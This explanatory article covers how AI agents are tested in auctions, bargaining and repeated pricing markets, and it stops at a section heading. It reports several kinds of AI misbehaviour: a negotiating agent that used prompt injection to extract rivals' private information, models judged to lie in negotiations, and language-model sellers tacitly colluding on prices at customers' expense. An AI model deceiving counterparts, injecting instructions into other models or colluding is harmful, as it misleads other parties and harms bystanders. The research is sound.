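# Testing AI agents in competitive and mixed-motive environments

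## Why agents with their own interests need a different kind of test

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions to pursue an objective, such as a policy learned by trial and reward or a language model with access to tools. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Multi-agent evaluation tests such agents alongside others in auctions, negotiations, markets and simulated societies, where one agent's choices change what the others can get. Researchers have tested simple programs this way since at least 1980. The need for such tests has grown as people and firms give agents tasks in which their principals' interests partly conflict.

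*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes two AI assistants trying to book the same holiday accommodation on the same date for different users. The assistants might bid against each other, or one might give way in return for a payment that it can spend on something its user cares about more. Whether one assistant bid well depends on what the other did, so the evaluator cannot write an answer key in advance, as they could for an arithmetic test.

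Hammond, Chan and colleagues observed in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (early 2025) that developers were still building and testing AI systems in isolation. They ran a small experiment to show what this misses. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, on American driving rules, under which cars pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another copy on Indian conventions, under which they pull to the left. Together, the trained models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Each model had learned a good rule, so a test of either one alone would have found nothing wrong.

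### Games and the prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists call this kind of situation a game. It consists of a set of players, the actions available to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. What an evaluator can measure depends on how the players' payoffs relate to each other.

In a purely competitive game between two players, whatever one gains the other loses. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an agent that picks each move at random with equal probability breaks even on average against any opponent. An evaluator can therefore measure an agent by how much the best possible opponent could win from it. In a purely cooperative game, all players share one objective, so the evaluator can compare the team's result with the best it could have reached. Mixed-motive games, in which interests partly coincide and partly conflict, have neither standard. *Coopetition-Gym v1*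 (Pant and Yu, 2026) states the difference mathematically. A cooperative problem reduces to finding the best joint plan, and a competitive one to minimax analysis, which looks for the strategy with the least bad worst case, but a mixed-motive problem can't be reduced to either.

Mixed motives are also the usual case. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) cites a classification of the simplest games, which have two players with two actions each. Counting only how each player ranks the outcomes, there are 144 such games, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Machine-learning researchers had nonetheless given much of their attention to chess, Go and poker, which are games of pure conflict. In the paper's rough keyword count, 10 to 15% of the multi-agent citations in machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers were to work on purely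 conflicting interests, compared with 2% in economics.

The best-known mixed-motive game is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it and in early 1950 persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry. Albert Tucker later supplied the story about prisoners and their sentences. The payoffs below are the most common in the literature (Glynatsi and Knight, 2020, *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies*). The first number in each cell is the first agent's payoff.

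| | Second agent cooperates | Second agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **First agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the second agent cooperates, the first gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If the second defects, the first gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. The first agent does better by defecting in both cases, so game theorists say that defection dominates. The same reasoning applies to the second agent. So both defect and each gets 1, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

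That pair of defections is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no agent gains by changing its own alone. It is the game's only equilibrium when the agents play once. Welfare, the total gain to all parties counted, is 6 if both agents cooperate, 5 if one exploits the other and 2 if both defect, so at the equilibrium the pair loses two thirds of what it could have had. A mixed-motive game is a social dilemma if each agent gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect.

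Regret is how much more an agent could have earned with its best alternative, given what the others did. In a single round of the dilemma, a defector always has zero regret, while an agent that cooperates with a cooperator has a regret of 2. A test that ranked agents by regret would therefore put the defector at the top, even though a pair of defectors would come last if pairs were ranked by welfare. An evaluator has to choose between these measures before running the test, since the choice can't be settled by collecting more data.

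Real markets don't come with a payoff table, so the standard approach is to run a simulator of the market, build a model of the game from the output, and analyze that model instead. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) surveys this approach. An equilibrium found this way holds only among the strategies the researcher included.

### How the field of opponents changes the result

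In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, the ranking of even two very simple strategies depends on their partners. One strategy always defects. The other, tit for tat, cooperates first and then copies its partner's previous move. With a partner who always cooperates, the defector scores 50 points and tit for tat scores 30. With a partner who plays tit for tat, the defector scores only 14 (5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine), while tit for tat still scores 30.

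The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran the most famous tests of this kind. He invited people to submit programs for the repeated dilemma and played each against all the others. Tit for tat won both of his tournaments, and for decades many readers considered it the best way to play. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the 63 original programs working again and reran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won about 63% of the reruns. They then added 209 strategies from a modern software library. In this field of 272, no original entry finished higher than sixteenth, and tit for tat was no longer the best of the original entries.

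Axelrod's second field suited tit for tat because entrants knew how the first tournament had gone, and many wrote programs that resembled the winner or cooperated readily with it. But it would be a mistake to treat the new winners as the best strategies instead. Eleven of the top sixteen in the large field came from automated training, and Glynatsi and Knight point out that their developers had trained such strategies against the same library that later supplied their opponents, so a high rank in that field was to be expected.

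A tournament's rules affect which strategies win as much as the opponents do. Glynatsi and Knight ran 195 strategies through 45,686 simulated tournaments of several types. Trained strategies did best when matches had a fixed number of turns. When each turn had some chance of being the last, strategies that mostly defect ranked highest, and they dominated once that chance reached about one in ten. A higher chance of ending makes matches shorter, which gives opponents less time to retaliate.

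### Testing an agent, a population or the rules

If a score belongs to a combination of agent, partners and rules, the evaluator has to decide which of these to vary.

The most familiar choice is to vary the agent. The evaluator fixes the rules and a set of other agents, the background population, and places the agent under test, the focal agent, among them. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, use this setup in their contest for language-model agents and repeat the test across several sets of rules and several kinds of partner, so that success in one unusual case counts for little. This kind of test helps a principal decide whether to delegate to an agent, or a developer decide whether to release it. Tomašev and colleagues cite early evidence that the more capable of two assistants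 negotiates the better deal for its user, which gives principals good reason to want such tests. But the better deal may come at the other user's expense, in which case the focal agent's score rises while total welfare stays the same.

A good score can also mislead about why an agent behaved as it did. In the ten-round dilemma, the most profitable plan against tit for tat is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, for 32 points. An agent with no concern for its partner would therefore cooperate in 90% of rounds. *M3-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents in mixed-motive games, tries to distinguish opportunism from goodwill by scoring an agent's reasoning and messages as well as its moves. This helps to the extent that the agent's written reasoning drives its behavior.

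Varying the population instead tests what happens when many such agents meet, and individual scores need not matter. Hammond and colleagues cite GovSim, a set of simulations in which groups of language-model agents fish a shared lake, graze a common pasture or manage industrial pollution. In the 2024 study, even the most advanced of the fifteen models kept the resource from collapse only 54% of the time, though models have improved a great deal since and that figure is dated. A population test can help a regulator or platform operator decide whether to admit large numbers of such agents, and under what monitoring. Hammond and colleagues say these tests may be hard to arrange because rival developers would have to bring their agents together and may not want to for commercial reasons.

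The third possibility is to vary the rules. Economists call the rules that turn agents' actions or reports into outcomes and payments a mechanism. Suppose three tenants share a thermostat, and their ideal temperatures are 18, 20 and 25 degrees. Each has an agent that reports a number. If the rule is to take the average, honest reports give 21, and the third agent can do better by reporting 37, which brings the average to exactly 25. If the rule is to take the middle report, honesty gives 20. Reporting 37 now changes nothing, and reporting a number below 20 only makes the room colder. The middle-report rule is strategy-proof, meaning that reporting one's true preferences is always a best choice. (It depends on each tenant liking a temperature less the further it lies from their ideal.)

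A strategy-proof mechanism may still leave some parties better off staying out. A mechanism satisfies voluntary participation if no party does worse by taking part than by staying out. If the third tenant could move to a building kept at 24 degrees at no extra cost, the middle-report rule would fail that condition, even if every tenant reported honestly.

A test of a mechanism is for whoever sets the rules, such as a marketplace operator or a legislature. In the prisoner's dilemma, it might compare the ordinary game with a version in which a binding contract fines defectors. The evaluator has to let the agents adapt to each version, or the result will mostly reflect habits they formed under other rules. Gurney (2026), in *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, proposes describing economic institutions separately from the agents that run them. Auctions, prices and bargaining developed among humans, who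 have private minds and each remain one person over time. Software agents need not share these limits, so a rule that works among people may work differently among programs that anyone can copy. Some rules that would suit such programs may not have a name yet.

### Cooperative AI

Much of the research on these questions is called cooperative AI. In 2020, Dafoe and colleagues defined its scope as AI research that helps individuals, human or machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare. They distinguish this from alignment, the problem of getting an agent to do what its principal intends. Alignment concerns the "vertical" relation between one principal and one agent, while cooperative AI concerns the "horizontal" relation among several principals whose preferences all count. Solving alignment does not ensure cooperation. Two agents that faithfully serve principals who care only about their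 own payoffs will both defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Hammond and colleagues argue more generally that capable and aligned agents can still produce disastrous outcomes together.

Dafoe and colleagues use "cooperative capability" to mean skill at reaching joint gains, which is not the same as niceness. They divide it into four parts and use small games to show why each is needed. The first is understanding. An agent may pass up a joint gain because it has misjudged what its partner prefers. The second is communication. Two hunters can each catch a hare alone, but they can catch a stag only together. They do best if one says "stag", and the other can believe it because the speaker has no reason to lie. Talk helps less when interests diverge. If two drivers are heading straight for each other, each wants the other to swerve, so each may ignore what the other announces.

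Commitment, the third part, can work where talk fails. If one agent in the prisoner's dilemma can bind itself to cooperate if and only if the other does, the other agent gets 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, instead of the 5 it could have earned by defecting against a cooperator, so it will cooperate. A commitment device is anything that binds an agent in a way others can rely on. The last part is institutions, the norms and formal rules that structure behaviour, where the study of agents overlaps with the study of mechanisms.

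None of this guarantees a benefit to anyone outside the group. In Tucker's story, the two prisoners cooperate by keeping silent, and the prosecutor loses. Glynatsi and Knight describe a similar case from a 2004 prisoner's dilemma tournament. A team from Southampton University entered 60 programs that could recognise one another and sacrificed their own points to raise a teammate's score. Three of them took the top places. Coordination that benefits the agents involved at the expense of a third party is called collusion, and its commercial form is price-fixing. Welfare therefore has to include people who are not players. If mutual cooperation earns two agents a combined 4 points more than mutual defection but bystanders lose 5, total welfare falls.

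The same skills can also be used for coercion. An agent that can make credible promises can also make credible threats, and one that understands its partner's needs also knows its partner's weaknesses. Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge this but still propose that large and broadly distributed gains in cooperative skill do more good than harm overall. They argue that cooperation by definition helps those who cooperate, while harm to outsiders is a side effect that may not follow. They also argue that gains in coercive skill should tend to cancel out when everyone has them, just as training all chess players leaves the balance between them unchanged. They add that larger cooperative groups seem to have fared better than smaller, parasitic ones in biological and cultural evolution.

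They offer this as a hypothesis, and it depends heavily on the "broadly distributed" condition. The chess analogy fails if only some players get lessons, and Tomašev and colleagues expect access to the most capable agents to be unequal.

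## Auctions and bargaining as tests with a calculable benchmark

Mixed-motive games generally have no correct answer to grade an agent against, but some simple auctions have something close to one. If the evaluator chooses the distribution of the bidders' values, auction theory gives an equilibrium bid for each value. The evaluator can then measure how far an agent's bid is from that benchmark and how much the difference costs. In bargaining, the best strategy is usually unknown, but an evaluator who has set the worst terms each party can accept can calculate how much the parties could gain by agreeing, how much each did gain, and how much of the possible gain they missed.

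### A first-price auction worked through

In a first-price sealed-bid auction, each bidder submits one bid without seeing the others, and the highest bidder wins and pays that bid. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) analyzes this format for markets in which AI providers bid to serve a user's request. A winner who values the item at v and pays p has a surplus of v − p, so bidding one's full value earns nothing even if the bid wins. A lower bid gives the bidder more surplus if it wins, but is less likely to win.

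Suppose there are two bidders, and each knows only its own value, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the rival bids half its value, its bids fall evenly between 0 and 0.5, so a bid of b in that range wins with probability 2b. A bidder with value v then has an expected surplus of 2b(v − b), which is largest when b = v/2. Bidding half one's value is thus the best reply to a rival who does the same, so it is a Bayes-Nash equilibrium for both to do so. This is the version of Nash equilibrium for players who know how the others' values vary but not what they are.

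A bidder with a value of 0.8 should therefore bid 0.4. It wins 80% of the time with a surplus of 0.4, so its expected surplus is 0.32. If it bids 0.6 instead, it always wins, because the rival never bids above 0.5, but its surplus is only 0.20. Its regret, averaged over the values the rival might have, is 0.12. In hindsight, even the equilibrium bidder could often have won for less, but it had no way of knowing that when it bid.

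Small bidding errors reduce the expected surplus only slightly here. A bid of 0.5 is 25% above the equilibrium bid, but it earns 0.30, which is only about 6% less than the equilibrium bid earns on average. A bid of 0.6 is 50% above equilibrium and loses more than a third of the expected surplus. An evaluator who reports only the distance from the equilibrium bid can therefore make a nearly harmless mistake look serious.

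The benchmark also depends on the rival. Against a rival who always bids 0.5, the equilibrium bid of 0.4 never wins, while a bid just above 0.5 earns almost 0.30.

*Open vs. Sealed* (2026), a paper on auctions among blockchain traders, derives the more general rule that each bidder should bid what it expects the highest rival value to be, given that this value is below its own. A rival value between 0 and 0.8 averages 0.4, which gives the answer above. With n bidders and evenly spread values, the equilibrium bid is (n − 1)/n times one's value, so with ten bidders the same agent should bid 0.72.

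### How language models bid

Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had language models bid in three-bidder auctions and compared their bids with human bids they reconstructed from published experiments (*LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*). They also ran second-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A bidder's own bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays, so the format is strategy-proof when each bidder knows its own value. The table gives the average distance from the theoretical bid, as a percentage of the average theoretical bid.

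| Auction | People | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, private values | 24.8% | 27.6% | 0.08% |
| Second-price, private values | 5.6% | 8.7% | 0.2% |
| First-price, common value | 47.6% | 60.0% | 30.2% |
| Second-price, common value | 18.2% | 40.6% | 14.8% |

GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model from August 2025, had almost no error in auctions where each bidder had its own private value for the item, so these auctions no longer distinguish between strong models. Common-value auctions were harder. In these, the item, such as an oil field, is worth the same to everyone, but each bidder has only a noisy estimate of its value. The bidder with the highest estimate tends to win, and that estimate is usually too high. An agent that ignores this overpays, which economists call the winner's curse.

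In clock auctions, the price rises in steps and each bidder decides at every step whether to stay in. GPT-5-mini stated the correct strategy for these auctions but did not complete the procedure in any run, so Shah and colleagues had no bids to score.

A model may also bid below its value out of habit, which an evaluator can test for by changing the payment rule. The equilibrium bid is below the bidder's value in a first-price auction, equal to it in a second-price auction and above it in a third-price auction, where the winner pays the third-highest bid. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) found that GPT-4o bid 82 to 88% of its value under all three rules. The model also stated an intention to bid below its value about equally often under each rule. An evaluator who used only first-price auctions might have credited it with a strategic skill it did not have.

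### Using learning agents to test an auction

An evaluator can also do the reverse and use agents to study an auction that nobody can solve. Governments sell radio spectrum in iterative combinatorial auctions, in which companies bid on combinations of licenses over many rounds. The rules can fill more than 50 pages and often change between auctions. National auctions happen only every few years, so there is little data.

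d'Eon, Newman and Leyton-Brown (2024), in *Understanding Iterative Combinatorial Auction Designs via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested one rule change this way. In their simplified auction, two companies have each been bidding for three of four small licenses, and a larger license has become the better deal. To switch to it, a company must give up two small ones. If both try to switch at once, they would leave small licenses unsold, which the rules forbid, so the auctioneer can accept only some of the requests. Under the usual rule, the auctioneer picks a company at random and processes its whole request, so one company switches and the other stays where it was. Under the alternative, the auctioneer processes the licenses one at a time in random order. Most often each company then loses one small license, and neither has freed enough bidding eligibility to take the large one.

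d'Eon and colleagues ran two learning algorithms on 25 sets of company valuations under both rules, for 1,000 runs in total. When each company was uncertain enough about the other's valuation, the license-by-license rule could produce longer auctions, higher revenue and lower welfare. The agents had learned not to switch at the same time, and prices kept rising in the meantime. The researchers then replaced the learning agents with simple ones that always bid for whatever was most profitable at current prices. With these, the usual rule brought in more revenue, so a designer relying on simple bidders would have drawn the opposite conclusion about revenue.

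Such a comparison means little if the agents haven't finished learning. To check, d'Eon and colleagues searched for each agent's best reply to the others' fixed strategies and added up the agents' regrets, meaning how much each could gain by switching to its best reply. The sum, called NashConv, is zero at a Nash equilibrium. It reached exactly zero in 904 of the 1,000 runs, and they discarded the 24 runs that ended above 0.1.

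Checking exactly whether a set of strategies is an equilibrium requires an exhaustive search, which soon becomes impractical. A less exhaustive search can show that the strategies are not an equilibrium by finding a better reply, but if it finds none, one may still exist. When d'Eon and colleagues added a third company and a fifth small license, the exact check finished within an hour for only 46 of 100 runs of their better algorithm. The other algorithm mostly failed to get close to equilibrium. The economic result also changed. With three companies, the usual rule led to longer auctions, higher revenue and higher welfare. The original finding is therefore a poor guide to real spectrum auctions, which can have dozens of bidders, although the method did show how much the result depends on the number of bidders.

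An equilibrium with zero NashConv can still be unrealistic. Agents that train together can learn to rely on perfect coordination, which among real bidders would probably require illegal collusion. To make this less likely, d'Eon and colleagues had opponents act at random 1% of the time during training. Most games also have several equilibria, and the choice of algorithm affects which ones turn up most often, so they recommend reporting the whole range of outcomes rather than the average.

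### Bargaining with private limits

In the simplest bargaining problem, a seller has a lowest price they will accept and a buyer has a highest price they will pay, and neither knows the other's limit. If the seller's limit is $60 and the buyer's is $100, any price in between benefits both, and the total surplus is $40. A price of $75 gives the seller $15, or 37.5% of the surplus, and the buyer the remaining 62.5%. If the buyer's limit is below the seller's, both should walk away.

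The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, in general, no mechanism can guarantee every worthwhile trade while also giving both sides a reason to be honest, leaving neither worse off and needing no outside subsidy. We should therefore expect even excellent bargainers to miss some worthwhile trades.

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) tests agents by having them bargain over products from Craigslist and Amazon listings for up to ten rounds. Each agent knows its own price limit and can look up past prices. In free conversation, it is often unclear whether "I could maybe do $80" is an offer, so the researchers separated offers from talk. An agent makes a binding offer by calling one software function with a price, and accepts or rejects an offer by calling another. Its messages are not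 binding. The simulator can therefore calculate every result without a person or another model interpreting the conversation.

Five models played each other and themselves in both roles, which makes 25 pairings. Each pairing bargained over the same 600 items, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. A deal was possible on only 400 of the items. For those 400, the table shows each model's share of the surplus when it reached a deal, and that share multiplied by its deal rate.

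| Model | Buyer: share of surplus | Buyer: share × deal rate | Seller: share of surplus | Seller: share × deal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 46.3% | 77.0% | 73.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 43.4% | 72.6% | 66.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 33.1% | 49.6% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 32.1% | 57.7% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 21.0% | 57.6% | 54.7% |

OpenAI's o3 won in both roles. As a seller, it opened at about three times its limit, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then conceded faster than any other seller, and 95.6% of its negotiations ended in a deal. As a buyer, it conceded the most slowly and reached a deal in 98.0% of its negotiations. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer, yet had both the smallest share and the lowest deal rate, 86.4%. The five models differ in many ways, so the tournament can't establish that their opening prices caused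 the results. All five had also received the same written advice, which included opening aggressively.

o3's success had a cost for others. When no worthwhile deal existed, GPT-4.1 sold to o3 below its own limit in 11.5% of negotiations, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 9.5%. o3 itself almost never broke its limit. In these sales the item goes to a buyer who values it less than the seller does, so total welfare falls even if o3's principal gains.

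### Training a better bargainer

Bergemann and colleagues then used the same environment to train two small open models, Qwen3 with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned the models to imitate negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had conducted with itself, then trained them with reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1. Each model tried each negotiation eight times, and training strengthened the behavior in attempts that scored above the average of the eight.

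Imitation made the models hold out for better terms. The 8-billion-parameter model's share of the surplus as a seller against GPT-4.1 rose from 32.5% to 60.6%. But the 14-billion-parameter model's deal rate as a seller fell from 97.3% to 49.3%. Its average share in completed deals stayed below 70% at every price level, so it captured at most about a third of the available surplus overall, down from 38% before training. An evaluation that counted only completed deals would have shown an improvement instead of this loss.

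Reinforcement learning reversed both effects. The 14-billion seller's deal rate rose to 99.0%, but its share returned to 40.2%, almost exactly its starting level. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to the scoring, which gave an agent zero for the outcome whether it walked away or accepted a loss. Training therefore gave it no reason to prefer walking away from a bad deal. After this stage, the 8-billion seller accepted losing deals against o3-mini in 6.5% of the negotiations where no good deal existed, compared with 0.25% after imitation alone. The researchers propose an explicit penalty for breaking one's limit but have not tested it.

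### Warmth and firmness

Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, describe a competition at MIT in which people wrote prompts for negotiating agents. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, so they differed only in their instructions. Every agent met every other in three scenarios: the sale of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. The judges scored agents on the value they claimed, the value they created jointly, the impression they left on the other side and their speed. The preprint covers about 120,000 negotiations. The published study covers more than 180,000, according to Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, an article from MIT's business school.

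Agents with warmer prompts reached more deals. In the rental and job scenarios, where the parties could trade one issue against another, they also earned more points overall. Among completed deals, however, warmer agents got less and more dominant agents got more. Warmth therefore helped mainly by preventing talks from ending without a deal.

This can be reconciled with o3's success, because an agent can ask for three times its limit in a friendly tone. Vaccaro and colleagues scored the character of the prompts, while Bergemann and colleagues measured prices and concessions. The competition also illustrates a warning in *Agentic markets* that how well language models bargain depends strongly on how people prompt them. A ranking of models under one prompt may not hold under another.

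The overall winner had its agent work through goals, trade-offs and possible concessions before making an offer. One of the most successful agents at claiming value used prompt injection, slipping instructions into its messages to try to make the other models reveal their private information. The evaluator has to decide in advance whether to count gains made this way as bargaining skill.

### Comparisons with people

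*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on scenarios from MBA negotiation courses and ran 167 sessions with students finishing such courses at an elite American business school. In a negotiation over the price of a property, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the surplus on average and the students took 39.7%. GPT-5 was always the buyer, so its role may explain part of the gap. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, the same model's share often differed by 20 percentage points or more between roles.

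In a negotiation over a job offer with several issues, Zhu and colleagues balanced the roles and coached the students just beforehand. The students took 53.8%, but the difference from GPT-5 was not statistically significant, and the comparison included only 40 sessions.

When the parties negotiate over several issues, they can also increase their combined payoff. If a recruiter cares most about the start date and a candidate about salary, each can concede on what matters less to them. In another hiring scenario, pairs of students achieved an average of 87% of the largest possible combined payoff. Two copies of GPT-5 achieved 96%, and two copies of GPT-4.1 achieved 81%.

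The researchers also used language models to judge how often agents lied. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was about 40%, and Grok 4's was 11%. Agents that lied more than their opponents tended to take slightly more of the surplus, so ranking agents by profit alone can favor dishonest ones. Lying was often more common when agents negotiated only over price. The rate for o4-mini rose from 6% with several issues to 47% with price alone, perhaps because claims about costs or rival offers are hard to check.

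People and agents may bargain quite differently even when they earn the same amount. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 216 people trade colored chips for real money in groups of three. Green chips were worth 50 cents to everyone. Each player had private values of between 10 cents and a dollar for the other colors, and could propose three trades. The researchers gave the same starting positions to groups of language models and groups of Bayesian agents, programs that estimate the other players' values from the trades they accept or refuse. Because the researchers knew all the values, they could calculate the largest total gain that left nobody worse off.

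With three colors of chip, GPT-4o achieved 62% of this maximum and people achieved 59%. But people tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for, while GPT-4o often offered many chips in return for a few, and the other copies of GPT-4o usually accepted. The Bayesian agents asked for more chips than they offered and were often refused, yet they achieved 74 to 80% of the maximum across all versions of the game.

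The Bayesian agents' lead may be partly an artifact of the design. They assumed that a player would accept any trade that left it better off, which was true because they played only against copies of themselves. People often refuse offers that seem unfair, but Qian and colleagues did not mix the groups, so the agents never faced people. For the same reason, the results don't show how much GPT-4o's generosity would hurt it against a tougher opponent.

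Qian and colleagues also checked whether the player in each trade had missed a better deal. In one game, a player gained $1.80 by giving up nine of ten red chips. The next offer would have brought $2.00 for ten, but the player no longer had enough chips to accept it. The researchers call this forced regret, and found that GPT-4o often caused it by committing its chips too early. Unforced regret, which was common among people, occurs when a player could have taken the better deal but didn't.

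### A richer economy and a weaker benchmark

Companies usually bargain and bid as part of a larger process of buying materials, making things and competing for assets that will pay off later. *SidConArena* (Feng, Chen and He, 2026) combines these activities in an environment based on the board game Sidereal Confluence. In each turn, agents negotiate binding trades, convert some resources into others, and then bid in sealed auctions for colonies and technologies. Their score depends only on what they hold at the end of the game.

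When every player was a copy of the same model, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash did best. Most models could follow the rules but played poorly. One agent held a scarce item that two others wanted, and it accepted the first offer without asking the second buyer to beat it. Other agents made sensible-looking choices each turn but bought productive assets too late to benefit from them.

Feng and colleagues also report that agents misjudged the value of ships, the currency for auctions. GPT-4o-mini, for example, gave up three units of industry, with a listed value of 3, for one ship with a listed value of 1. This may well have been a mistake, but it can't be proven from the listed values. A ship can help win a technology that produces resources for the rest of the game, so it may be worth more than its listed value early on. The evaluator would have to solve the game to know how much more. A richer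 environment can reveal failures that a single auction can't, but the evaluator has to rely more on judgment to identify them.

### Values, time and goods

Even in a simple auction, the benchmark is accurate only if the assumed distribution of values is. Suppose high values are more common than in the example above, so that each bidder's value is the higher of two random draws between 0 and 1. The equilibrium bid for a value of 0.8 rises from 0.40 to 0.53. An agent that still bids 0.40 would look perfect to an evaluator who assumed evenly spread values, but it would be earning less than it could. Bergemann and colleagues had to make a similar assumption. Because Craigslist listings show only an asking price, they set the low end of each item's price range at half the asking price. A different assumption would change how often a deal is possible and how much there is to divide.

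The goods are also simple, because each chip's exact value is given in the instructions. But a person looking for a flat may not know how much a shorter commute is worth to them until they see the alternatives, and an agent acting for them has to find out. An agent that scores well in all of these tests could still misjudge what the person wants and bargain skillfully for the wrong thing.

Most of the tests are also short. PieArena allows six rounds of messages, and Shah and colleagues' main auctions happen once, so bidders have no later dealings to protect. SidConArena runs longer, but because its trades are binding, no agent can break a promise or earn a reputation for keeping one. Single auctions also hide bidder collusion. Two companies that bid against each other every month could take turns winning at a low price. An evaluator who saw only one of those auctions might find a company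 that values the item highly bidding almost nothing, and would record the low bid as a mistake.

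## Repeated pricing markets and how to detect collusion

To catch companies that take turns winning at a low price, an evaluator has to watch the same agents meet many times. The usual test is a repeated pricing market. A few agents sell similar products, and in every period each sets a price without knowing what the others will charge. Customers then buy, and each seller sees all the prices and its own profit. The evaluator tells each agent to maximize its long-run profit and gives no hint about how to treat its rivals. Customers aren't players, but they pay more if the sellers coordinate.

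Sellers in a cartel agree on prices, while sellers in tacit collusion keep prices high without an agreement because each expects the others to retaliate if it cuts its price. The distinction matters in court because antitrust law generally requires an agreement for collusion to be illegal.

### The collusion index

The evaluator writes the formula for customer demand and can therefore calculate two reference points. Competitive profit is what the sellers earn at the Nash equilibrium of a single period. Monopoly profit is what they would earn if one owner set all the prices to maximize the total. The collusion index places the observed profit between them:

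(observed − competitive) / (monopoly − competitive)

If competitive profit is 10, monopoly profit is 20 and the sellers earn 17, the index is 7/10, or 0.7.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) describes a market with four sellers, each with a cost of 1.00 per unit. At the competitive equilibrium, each charges 1.33 and earns 0.08 per period. At the monopoly price of 2.05, each earns 0.20. If one seller cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05, its profit rises to 0.34 and each rival's falls to 0.08.

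The cut therefore gains 0.14 in one period. But if the rivals respond by moving to the competitive price, the seller that cut loses 0.12 per period compared with before the cut, so after two periods it has lost more than it gained. A seller that expects this response does better to leave its price alone, which is how tacit collusion can be an equilibrium without any agreement.

The index can be the same for very high and very low prices, because profit is low in both cases. If all four sellers charge 3.00, most customers buy nothing, and the index is about −0.4. If all four charge 1.14, the index is also about −0.4, though customers are far better off. Lee therefore calculates a second index from prices instead of profits. It is about 2.3 in the first case and −0.3 in the second.

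### Q-learning sellers

In the best-known experiment of this kind, from 2020, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues used Q-learning programs as two competing sellers. A Q-learning program keeps a running estimate of what each action earns in each situation, usually picks the action with the highest estimate, and sometimes tries another at random. The two programs could not communicate and received only past prices and their own results, yet they learned to charge well above the competitive price.

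The researchers then forced one of the trained sellers to cut its price. The other responded by cutting its own, and over several periods both returned to the high price. This was stronger evidence of collusion than the high price alone, which the sellers might have reached by accident.

Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) also found that Q-learning bidders in repeated first-price auctions learned to bid low, at the auctioneer's expense, while those in second-price auctions did not. A bidder in a first-price auction has an incentive to outbid its rival by the smallest possible step, which helps two learners return to low bids after one of them experiments. A bidder in a second-price auction doesn't have this incentive.

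It was never clear how much collusion between Q-learning sellers mattered for real companies, because these sellers need long and costly training and competitors can easily exploit them once they are running.

### Language models as sellers

A language model needs no such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024, most recently extended in August 2026) had two copies of GPT-4 set prices in the same kind of market for 300 periods. Each period, each agent received the prices and its own sales and profits from the last 100 periods, along with the plans and insights it had written for itself the period before. The agents could not send messages, and their instructions did not identify the competitor as a computer.

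The experiment compared two prompts, with 21 runs each. Both made long-run profit the top priority and told the agent to explore different strategies. The first also told it not to undermine profitability. The second encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and mentioned that undercutting a competitor's price usually increases sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to much higher ones, with profits close to those of a monopoly. When asked whether undercutting increases sales, agents with the first prompt consistently answered yes, so the second prompt did not lead to lower prices by telling agents something new.

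GPT-4 is now a very old model, but Fish and colleagues also found above-competitive prices with GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort. The result held when they added noise, made demand unequal or had the sellers use different algorithms. When they had language models bid against each other in first-price auctions, the results again resembled those of the Q-learning studies.

A shopkeeper could easily write the first prompt without intending to fix prices. Asking the model about the risk wouldn't help much, because when the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it might lead them to collude, its answer was no. The CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026), guidance from Britain's competition regulator, suggests that companies consider adding explicit anti-collusion constraints, but these may not be enough. In an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, cited by Lee, a ban in the prompt did not reduce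 collusion, but outside enforcement did.

### Changing an agent's plans

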